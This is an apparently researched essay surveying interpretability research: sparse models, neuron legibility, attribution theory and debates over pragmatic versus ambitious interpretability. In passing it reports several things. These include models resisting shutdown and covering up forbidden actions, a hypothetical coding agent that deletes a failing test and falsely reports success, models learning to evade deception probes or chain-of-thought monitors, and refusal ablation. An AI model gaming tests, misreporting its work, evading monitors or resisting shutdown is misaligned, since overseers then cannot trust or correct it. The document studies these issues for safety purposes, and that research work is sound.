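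They then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of each model as they could while it still did the task well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses two neurons early in the model. One detects any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The circuit still does the task when the team removes the rest of the model, and the model fails when they remove only the circuit.

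The quotation circuit and the 26-head circuit are not directly comparable, because they perform different tasks and consist of different kinds of parts. A single attention head in GPT-2 small has nearly 200,000 parameters, so 26 heads contain about five million. The account of the quotation circuit describes individual neurons and connections, and would fit in a few lines of code.

In a harder example, the model has to decide how many brackets to close in a nested list. The team found that it estimates the list's depth by averaging a signal over the earlier text. This implied that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the model did make mistakes on such lists. Because the explanation predicted a new failure, it is more valuable than one that only fits the examples it came from.

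The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody can build a leading model this way. The team also left large parts of even these small models unexplained. They have tried to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one so that researchers could study the ordinary model through the sparse one, but that work is at an early stage.

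### Dividing up the parameters

Parameter decomposition divides up the parameters that carry out a network's computation, whereas autoencoders divide up the activations that result from it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the idea in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). They look for components that are as simple as possible and add up to the network's parameters, with only a few components needed for any one input.

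Later that year, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey made the method easier to scale in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They write each table of weights *W* as a sum of very simple tables, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to one other:

*W* = Σ *u*꜀*v*꜀ᵀ

A small additional network estimates the importance *g*꜀ of each component *c* for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each component by a random number between *g*꜀ and 1, so a component with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training rewards low importance values but penalises any change in the network's output, so a component can get a low value only if shrinking it has little effect on the output for that input.

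These components can add up to 100% of a model's parameters, whereas no autoencoder fully reconstructs its activations, but researchers still have to work out what each component does. The 2025 papers tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms were already known. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, published that year by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, described the technique as being in its very early days. Goodfire also conceded that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can ultimately explain.

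Goodfire has since applied a newer version, VPD, to a language model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) points out that VPD found fewer active components in the layers of neurons than there are neurons. If each neuron held many unrelated mechanisms, we would expect more components than neurons. VPD might have missed some components, but the result fits with other recent evidence that single neurons are easier to understand than researchers had thought.

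### The dispute over legible neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best evidence for superposition, which Cammarata had helped to collect. The most famous example was a neuron in Inception v1, an early image recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes that the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

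Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it.

The essay's strongest evidence comes from retraining Inception v1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than combining unrelated ones. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not make Inception v1's last layer hard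 to interpret. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more information.

For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the essay counts each sign as a separate "pole". About 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In the 2023 OpenAI project, which Cammarata started, the comparable figure was 1.7% by the most generous measure.

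Much of the difference comes from better tools, but some depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization. Someone who sees only the final neuron might call its jobs unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with the threshold for weak activations and how broadly one defines a single concept.

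Goodfire published more exact measurements a month later. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that a component called a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, known as experts. They report three main results:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.
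- Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, when the alternative was random text.
- When they disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they recovered 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.

The last result is the most informative because it resembles Gao's substitution test for a complete explanation. The 95% result is easier to achieve, since text that activates a Colorado neuron is much easier to tell apart from random text than from a passage about Utah. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really have several unrelated meanings.

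Shone and Dunlap (2026) soon tested parts of the argument in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one neuron responds to both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes the word "John" for both. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

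*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) was less encouraging. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for one token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The paper also found that Goodfire's count left out one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model Goodfire studied needs 12% of its active neurons to stay within the limit, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire kept.

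For explaining an output, the number of neurons matters more than the share. Even if each of those 286,000 neurons has a clear description, nobody can read that many for each token, and the descriptions do not explain how the neurons work together.

Linsefors accepts that neurons are probably free of superposition but still expects it in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each token's position that carries information between layers. If that is right, researchers can interpret the neurons directly but still have to separate the overlapping signals that pass between them.

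*Media Monitor* also reports three critical responses. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

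### Why 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Cammarata's figure is about 9,000 times Hilton's, but they are shares of different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose activity has a recognisable theme. Hilton's figure is a share of the whole computation, and ARC's standard for explaining that requires deducing from the network's structure what it will do. Every neuron in a network could have a recognisable theme while almost none of the computation was explained by that standard.

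| Figure | What it is a share of | What would remain even at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 65% (Templeton and colleagues) | Variance in the activations at one layer | What the features mean and how they interact |
| About 25% (Lindsey and colleagues) | Prompts they tried that gave satisfying insight | The parts of each computation that the graph omits |
| 87% (Wang, Variengien and colleagues) | The preference for the right name in one type of sentence | Every other behaviour |
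| About 90% (Cammarata) | Neuron poles with one main job | How neurons combine to produce an output |
| 73% (Tigges and colleagues) | Repairable damage from disabling a neuron | Weak activations, and the effect of replacing many neurons at once |
| Under 0.01% (Hilton) | The inner workings of leading models | Nothing, if "inner workings" covers everything |

Hilton's number is best read as a rough judgement, because researchers have no agreed way to count a model's inner workings. It is still closer to what most people mean when they ask how much of a model researchers understand. Cammarata's work matters because it could make future progress faster, even though little of the whole model has been explained so far. If neurons are usable units, researchers can study a model directly and avoid the errors that autoencoders introduce.

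### Long runs by AI agents

Nearly all these figures concern a model's prediction of a single token. People increasingly use models as agents, which work through a task for hours by writing plans, running programs and reading the results. Such a run can involve hundreds of thousands of tokens, and each one becomes part of the input for the next.

In 2025 Anthropic said that understanding one attribution graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. At two hours per graph, understanding one graph per token for an agent's 100,000-token run would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. Automation can greatly reduce this, and Goodfire already uses AI agents to write and test its neuron descriptions. But 100,000 correct graphs would still not explain why the agent chose one plan over another during the run. Someone would have to find the tokens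 where the agent made that decision and trace the influence of everything it had read before them.

Small errors also accumulate. If a substitute network agreed with the original on half of all tokens, and each match were independent, it would have about a one in a million chance of matching 20 in a row. In practice, many tokens are easy to predict and the matches are not independent, but a single different choice early in a run can still change what an agent does later. Researchers can avoid this by feeding the substitute the original model's text at every step, but they are then explaining each token given the text before it, not how the whole run unfolds.

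An average over ordinary text may also be a poor guide to the situations that matter most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes Goodfire's results but notes that researchers took up this work largely to explain and predict unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. An agent that has been working for hours on an unfamiliar problem is often in such a situation, and loss could rise much more there than the 2.9% rise in average loss suggests.

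Agents can also compensate for damage in a way that resembles self-repair. If an experimenter deletes a step from an agent's notes, the agent may work it out again and reach the same result, even though it relied on the deleted step the first time.

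## What makes a partial understanding useful

A partial understanding of a model is a tested answer to a stated question about it, without an explanation of the whole model. Researchers gained one when they swapped Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku to test whether the model uses the state to complete the Dallas sentence. Someone who has only labelled a feature "Texas" does not yet have a partial understanding, because they haven't tested whether the label is wrong.

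An answer can pass its test and still be of little use to anyone. Three further tests help to identify the useful ones:

- **Prediction:** does the answer predict something that nobody has observed yet?
- **Decision:** would someone act differently because of it?
- **Baseline:** did the method that produced it do better than the cheapest alternative?

Research on refusal shows how a partial understanding can predict a model's behavior. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues computed a steering vector from chat models' activations on harmful and harmless requests, and proposed that its direction controls whether a model refuses. If so, removing the direction should make a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Both happened in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels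 and colleagues recommend predictions like these about a model's behavior. They consider it weaker evidence to show that a feature is "causally meaningful" and has a plausible label, because that only relates one interpretability concept to another.

When a developer decides how to respond to a model's action, the reason for the action often matters as much as the action itself. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for "model forensics", the investigation of why a model did something alarming, on the grounds that many such actions have turned out to have harmless explanations. If a model sabotaged a task because it misread its instructions, the developer should rewrite them, but if it was trying to avoid oversight, the developer may need to withdraw the model. Google DeepMind's team traced a Gemini model's apparent resistance to shutdown to conflicting instructions, and a clearer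 prompt fixed the problem.

Evidence from inside a model may not be enough to change a decision, though. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a company is unlikely to withdraw a valuable model on the evidence of its activations alone if the model has not visibly done anything wrong. Researchers can get around this by using the model's internals to bring out behaviour that anyone can see. Anthropic did this when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising that it was being tested, and the model then misbehaved in tests it had been passing.

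The right baseline depends on what researchers have available. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore a sensible choice when researchers have no labelled examples, but a poor one when they have plenty. An answer that fails the baseline test can still be true and useful, but researchers could have found it more easily another way.

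### Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025 it announced a move to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, partly because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. The team also thought models had become much more interesting to study, since they now showed behaviour such as deception and cheating on tasks. Researchers had also become better at building "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a particular problem so that there is a known answer to look for.

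The team worries mainly that interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves. Its solution is to start with a goal for future models, which it calls a North Star, and then choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked this way on a project that Nanda's team supervised. They wanted to control what a model learns from fine-tuning when the data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For example, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. For the proxy task, they used data in which every example contained such a cue, and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for the unwanted concept from the model's activations during fine-tuning.

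Nanda and colleagues judge a proxy task by whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. They also warn that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). A lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by flagging when a model writes "I should lie now", and still miss every lie that a model plans more carefully.

The team allows for curiosity too, but within limits. It suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for an objective test of whatever turned up. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, for instance, wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They took text written by the reasoning model and compared its prediction for each token with that of the original model, using the standard measure

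D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*))

where *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*) are the probabilities that the reasoning model and the original model give to token *t*. The measure is zero when the two models agree exactly. It was small almost everywhere, and the main exceptions were at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the model goes back over its work and begins with "Wait". If the researchers supplied the "Wait", the original model could continue fairly well.

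This suggested that the original model could already correct itself but didn't do so at the right times. Venhoff and Arcuschin tested this by having the original model write the text and using the reasoning model only to determine when to go back. At those points, they added a steering vector. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They learned something about what the training added without being able to explain how either model solves a problem.

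The team also advises researchers to try simple methods first (prompting, reading the chain of thought, probes and steering vectors) and to develop something more complicated only if these fail. Nanda and colleagues used to think that methods that look inside a model were inherently more rigorous than those that don't, but they now say that both kinds can mislead.

The argument depends on premises that a reader might not share. The team's priority is for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to go well, and it wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It gives particular weight to the possibility that such AI is only two to five years away. Someone who mainly wants to understand neural networks has less reason to start from a safety goal. Nanda and colleagues think even this person should check their insights against objective tasks,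 and that short-term feedback would speed up the research even if powerful AI were 20 years away.

They call ambitious work "one bet among several" and do not say it should stop, but they think an additional researcher would probably achieve more with the pragmatic approach. More controversially, they demand that ambitious work meet the same standard as all other work, which is success on tasks.

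### The record of sparse autoencoders

The team's best evidence for that standard is its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 working on them and mostly measured how accurately they reconstructed activations. New designs improved that score, but nobody knew what a better score would let researchers do.

The team learned more from a specific prediction. A classifier that uses a few readable features should respond to the concept itself, and not to accidental patterns in its training examples. It should therefore cope better with unfamiliar kinds of text. In a progress update in March 2025, the team tested this on the detection of harmful requests:

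- An ordinary probe, trained directly on the model's activations, was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request that were not in its training data.
- A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples.
- A classifier that used about 20 features fitted the training examples and did well on similar ones, but was clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of request.
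- Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

Probes trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests the autoencoder lost some of the relevant information.

A broader comparison that year had similar results. Subhash Kantamneni, Josh Engels and colleagues tested autoencoder-based probes on 113 datasets, including under difficult conditions such as few examples or wrong labels. The probes sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of those methods did not consistently improve results.

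Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, or making a model forget something. In 2024 Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models by suppressing related autoencoder features. Setting the features to zero had little effect. Setting them to negative values worked, but doing this to many features at once had side effects at least as bad as those of an existing method that needs no autoencoder. The existing methods are themselves weak, since Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

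Autoencoders have a better record at finding things that nobody was looking for. While using them to study why models make things up, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across features that seemed to indicate whether the model knew any facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make a model invent an answer when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or say "I don't know" to an easy question. Researchers have also used autoencoders to discover that models sometimes plan ahead, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

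Labelled examples define a concept more directly than a list of features that an autoencoder learned for no particular purpose. But collecting examples requires knowing which concept to look for, so the list is useful to someone who does not know. Nanda's team reached much the same conclusion and gave autoencoders a lower priority, because it thought they were not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

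Other teams still use sparse autoencoders, largely for exploration. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), published the same day as the essay by Nanda's team, describes how OpenAI compares a model before and after a fine-tuning run that made it misbehave. OpenAI's researchers first select the features whose activations changed most, which gives them a short list of possible causes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described autoencoders as "a valuable tool" and introduced a new variant.

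### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year, away from decomposing models into parts and towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One of several reasons Lindsey gives is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants to develop, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

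Reading the chain of thought is one of the simple methods worth trying first, and it was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in the shutdown case. But it is a strong baseline only while models write down most of what matters. If they stop, methods that examine a model's internals will outperform it more often, even if those methods don't improve. Such methods can still be simple. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, for example, proposes 18 signs of misaligned thinking and uses linear probes to look for them.

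Lindsey also notes that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating such incidents need to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to its behavior, and they have to explain their findings to the public. Another reason is that Anthropic wants to anticipate how its training will affect the alignment of future models.

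The team still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training to new situations. It plans to study this at several levels of abstraction, so it no longer assumes that every explanation must start with the smallest components. Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what safety work needs now and would apply even if a full decomposition were possible.

The two companies' teams differ over how closely tasks should guide research. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful along the way. Their example is a project led by Christina Lu that started with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. After a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. This finding let them ask a measurable question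 for the first time, such as whether holding the model to that direction makes it harder to manipulate. Nanda and colleagues accept that starting this project with a proxy task might have led nowhere. They also point out that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there are many easy discoveries to make. They doubt that most researchers can rely on either.

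### The case for deeper understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao compares the two approaches to two ways of debugging a program. A programmer can repeatedly add lines that print a few values and run the program again, but each run reveals only a little, and the resulting picture may be misleading. Alternatively, the programmer can pause the program in a debugger and inspect its internal state, which may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks the equivalent of a debugger would help most when different explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that is scheming against its developers may behave as well as an honest one while anyone is watching.

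The comparison is a good argument for better tools but a weaker one for complete understanding. Programmers regularly use debuggers on software they only partly understand, to look up the values relevant to the fault. The first reader to reply to Gao made the related point that a vision for debugging would look quite different from one for full understanding.

Gao also argues that understanding matters because future models will probably be very different from current ones. People who fix broken software by changing settings until it works have no idea when it will break again. Someone who understands why a safety method works can better predict which changes would undermine it. Gao adds that many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are only hoping the methods will last long enough.

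Nanda and colleagues would agree that knowledge has to carry over, but they argue that most facts about today's models will not matter later, while evidence about which methods work may. They are also wary of studying very small models like GPT-2 small, whose peculiarities may not appear in larger ones. Gao instead hopes that making a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, would teach researchers how to do the same for GPT-2 and then for later models. Nobody has yet made the interpretable GPT-1, so there is little evidence either way. The reader who thinks full understanding is unattainable still expects many of the ambitious projects to hold up better as AI changes, and wants them to continue.

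Another reader of Gao's essay argued that pragmatic methods are limited. If a developer trains a model until a deception probe stops reacting, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the probe misses. Using the probe only to compare finished models would slow this process, but would still favour models that escape detection. A developer who understood where the deception came from could remove the cause. This reader accepts that the ambitious work has to succeed in time, and would call a project promising if it might lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Ten years is the longest Nanda's team would consider, so much of the disagreement is about how much time is left.

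A more general objection is that nobody can foresee the uses of a deep discovery. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before developing his theory, trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world and considering only plans that would work within ten years. On this view, researchers who always ask what their work is for will avoid the questions that lead to breakthroughs.

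One reader replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could reduce the risks from AI substantially without anyone "solving" the problem. Another noted that open-ended curiosity was also one of the main causes of AI progress, and so of the risks. The historical examples are also a biased sample, because people remember Newton and Darwin for theories that worked. To know whether curiosity is a good strategy, we would also have to count the people who followed it and found nothing. The objection is still a good reason for the field to fund some research with no foreseeable use, even if most individual researchers should follow Nanda's advice.

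*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different criticism, that task scores tend to displace understanding. The essay describes two imaginary scoreboards, one for what researchers have learned about a model and one for how much they have improved some measure. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of extra work, and the resulting methods have to compete with simpler ones that avoid it. The projects that survive are the ones that score best on the measure, whether or not researchers learned anything from them.

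The essay's main example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). It consists of two copies of the language model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, those with this tool did better than those without it.

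Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and the tool may describe thoughts that the activation does not contain. The critic concludes that it fails as an explanation and may also fail as a safety tool. The first conclusion is fair, because a high score on the benchmark does not explain how the model works. The second is too strong, because a tool that is sometimes wrong can still help researchers decide where to look. They can then check its findings with independent methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

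Nanda and colleagues partly answer the charge. They distinguish projects that offer a new method from projects that offer an insight, and insist on comparisons with simpler methods mainly for the former. An insight has to make a nontrivial prediction that turns out to be right. For example, Venhoff and Arcuschin did not have to show that their way of comparing two models was the best, because they contributed a finding about reasoning. This distinction protects work aimed at understanding in principle, but benchmark scores are easier to compare than the value of insights, so the critic's worry about which projects get to continue remains.

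### Sorting the narrower questions

Suppose a coding agent cannot fix a program, so it deletes the test that the program fails and then reports that every test has passed. "Why did it do that?" is too vague to have a tested answer, but it contains several questions that are not:

| Question | In this case | What an answer might change |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs produced the behaviour? | Did the instruction to "make all tests pass" lead to the deletion? | The wording of the instruction |
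| Where in training did it come from? | Did earlier training tasks reward the model for deleting tests? | The training tasks or the way developers score them |
| What did the model represent while it worked? | Did it register that the user would object? | What a monitor looks for |
| What values has the model acquired? | Does it generally put a good score ahead of what the user wants? | Whether to release the model |

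Three of these questions call for attribution, which means assigning shares of responsibility for an output *f*(*x*). *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. One scores every word of the input, another every training example, and the third every part of the network. Different research communities developed them separately, but the paper shows that they rely on the same few techniques.

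The most direct technique is to remove one item and measure the change:

score of item *i* = *f* with everything − *f* without *i*

Testing the effect of removing a word or a neuron takes one extra run of the model. Testing the effect of removing a training example requires retraining the model without it, so researchers who study training data rely heavily on approximations.

Removing items one at a time can also give misleading results. Suppose the agent's instructions contain two sentences that demand passing tests, and either one is enough to make it delete the test. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero, even though removing both would prevent the deletion. Self-repair causes the same problem inside a network.

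A standard remedy is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It averages the difference that an item makes when added to every possible subset *S* of the other items:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of items and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the items in *S* are present. In the example, *v* is 1 if the agent deletes the test and 0 if it doesn't. Adding either sentence to an empty set of instructions raises *v* from 0 to 1, and adding it when the other is already there makes no difference. Each case has a weight of ½, so each sentence scores ½. Because *n* items have 2ⁿ subsets, researchers have to estimate the scores for anything larger than a toy example.

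The right score depends on the question. The first score correctly shows that deleting any one sentence would change nothing, while the second shows which sentences contributed. Researchers therefore have to specify their question before they compute either score.

The question about values is harder to state this way. Attribution starts from an output already observed, but a value is a tendency that should appear across many situations, including some nobody has tried. Researchers could identify the sentence, training tasks and features behind the deleted test and still not know whether the agent would also hide a security flaw to finish on time.

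## Which inputs produce a behaviour

When a coding agent deletes a test that its program fails, an investigator can ask which words in the instructions contributed to the deletion, what is the smallest change to them that would have prevented it, and which untried instructions would have the same result. Answering one question often leaves the others open, and researchers use different methods for each.

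### Scoring the parts of an input

Researchers call the method of removing one item at a time leave-one-out attribution. Gradient attribution instead measures how fast the output *f* would change if item *i* changed very slightly:

score of item *i* = ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

This works for words too, because a language model converts each token into a list of numbers. It also takes little computation. Zhang and colleagues note that one or a few passes through the network give the gradient for every item at once, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate run for each item and Shapley values need far more runs.

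A prompt with two important words shows how the three methods differ. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent. If the model needs both words, *f* = *x*₁*x*₂. If either word is enough, *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂. With both words present, the output is 1 in either case, and the scores are:

| | Leave-one-out | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs both words | 1 each | 1 each | ½ each |
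| Either word is enough | 0 each | 0 each | ½ each |

When both words are needed, adding one to an empty prompt does not change the output, and adding it after the other raises the output by 1. Each word's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, ½. The value is also ½ when either word is enough, as with the two sentences in the coding agent's instructions.

Shapley values always add up to the whole effect, which here is 1, while the leave-one-out scores add up to 2 in one case and 0 in the other. But someone who saw only the Shapley values could not tell whether deleting a word would change the output.

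The gradient matches leave-one-out here only because both formulas change smoothly between 0 and 1. A model that outputs 1 whenever *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 1.5 also needs both words, but its gradient is zero when both are present, because slightly reducing either input would not bring the sum below 1.5. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, but deleting a word changes its input from 1 to 0.

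### What the impossibility results rule out

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of popular methods cannot reliably answer such questions. The class contains every method with two properties:

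- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

Both properties sound desirable. SHAP, the most widely used way of applying Shapley values to a model's inputs, has them. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input, has them too.

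The problem arises even with a single input. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant a 70% chance of approval, while the average applicant has a 50% chance. Any complete method must give income a score of +20 percentage points. That score would be the same whether earning slightly more raised, lowered or had no effect on this applicant's chance, because it compares the applicant with the average applicant rather than with people on similar incomes.

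The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide whether the output depends on that feature near a particular input. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding none, each taken for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

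Flipping a coin without looking at the model would score ½ on both, so these scores guarantee nothing better than guessing. The proof assumes a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further away, as ordinary neural networks are.

A worst-case theorem might not matter for the networks that people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and two related methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on the images.

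Attribution still has several uses despite these results. All the common methods describe linear models correctly, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. SHAP correctly divides the difference between a model's output and its average output among the inputs, but this division is not a forecast of what would happen if an input were edited.

A more direct way to make the forecast is to edit the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes if the output never changes faster than some rate *L*. To find out whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, they try *n* random values and detect such an effect with probability

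1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting the effect, with no false alarms. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features.

Without a limit on how fast the output can change, the model could do anything between the tested values. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this point more generally for tables of data. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict on other inputs. If we know only that the model is a differentiable function, its gradient at one point is uninformative, because countless functions share that value and slope but differ everywhere else. The gradient becomes informative once we know that the model's slopes and curvature are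 small. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Nobody has shown that large language models are simple in the required way, so an attribution score for a prompt is best treated as a suggestion about what to edit first.

Attribution has a further problem when people want to draw conclusions about a type of model rather than just one trained copy. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider features that carry much the same information, such as an applicant's income and ratio of debt to income. A model can rely on either, and which one may depend on the random seed used in training. They give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can at once reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. Rankings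 were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models makes the ranking stable, but interchangeable features then tie. None of this prevents anyone from finding out which feature a particular model uses.

### The smallest change that alters the output

A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that gets a different output. If *c*(*x*) is the model's decision on input *x*, the task is to find the smallest change *v* for which

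*c*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *c*(*x*)

For a prompt, *v* might be a few changed words. Searching for such changes rarely guarantees finding the smallest one, and a larger change shows only that one other input gets a different output. Choosing the edit to test a hypothesis is therefore more useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends this as a test of understanding, because researchers who know why a model does something should be able to find a minimal change to the prompt that stops it.

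The essay's example is the shutdown study from the previous section. Palisade Research had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, which looked like evidence of a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recreated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*.

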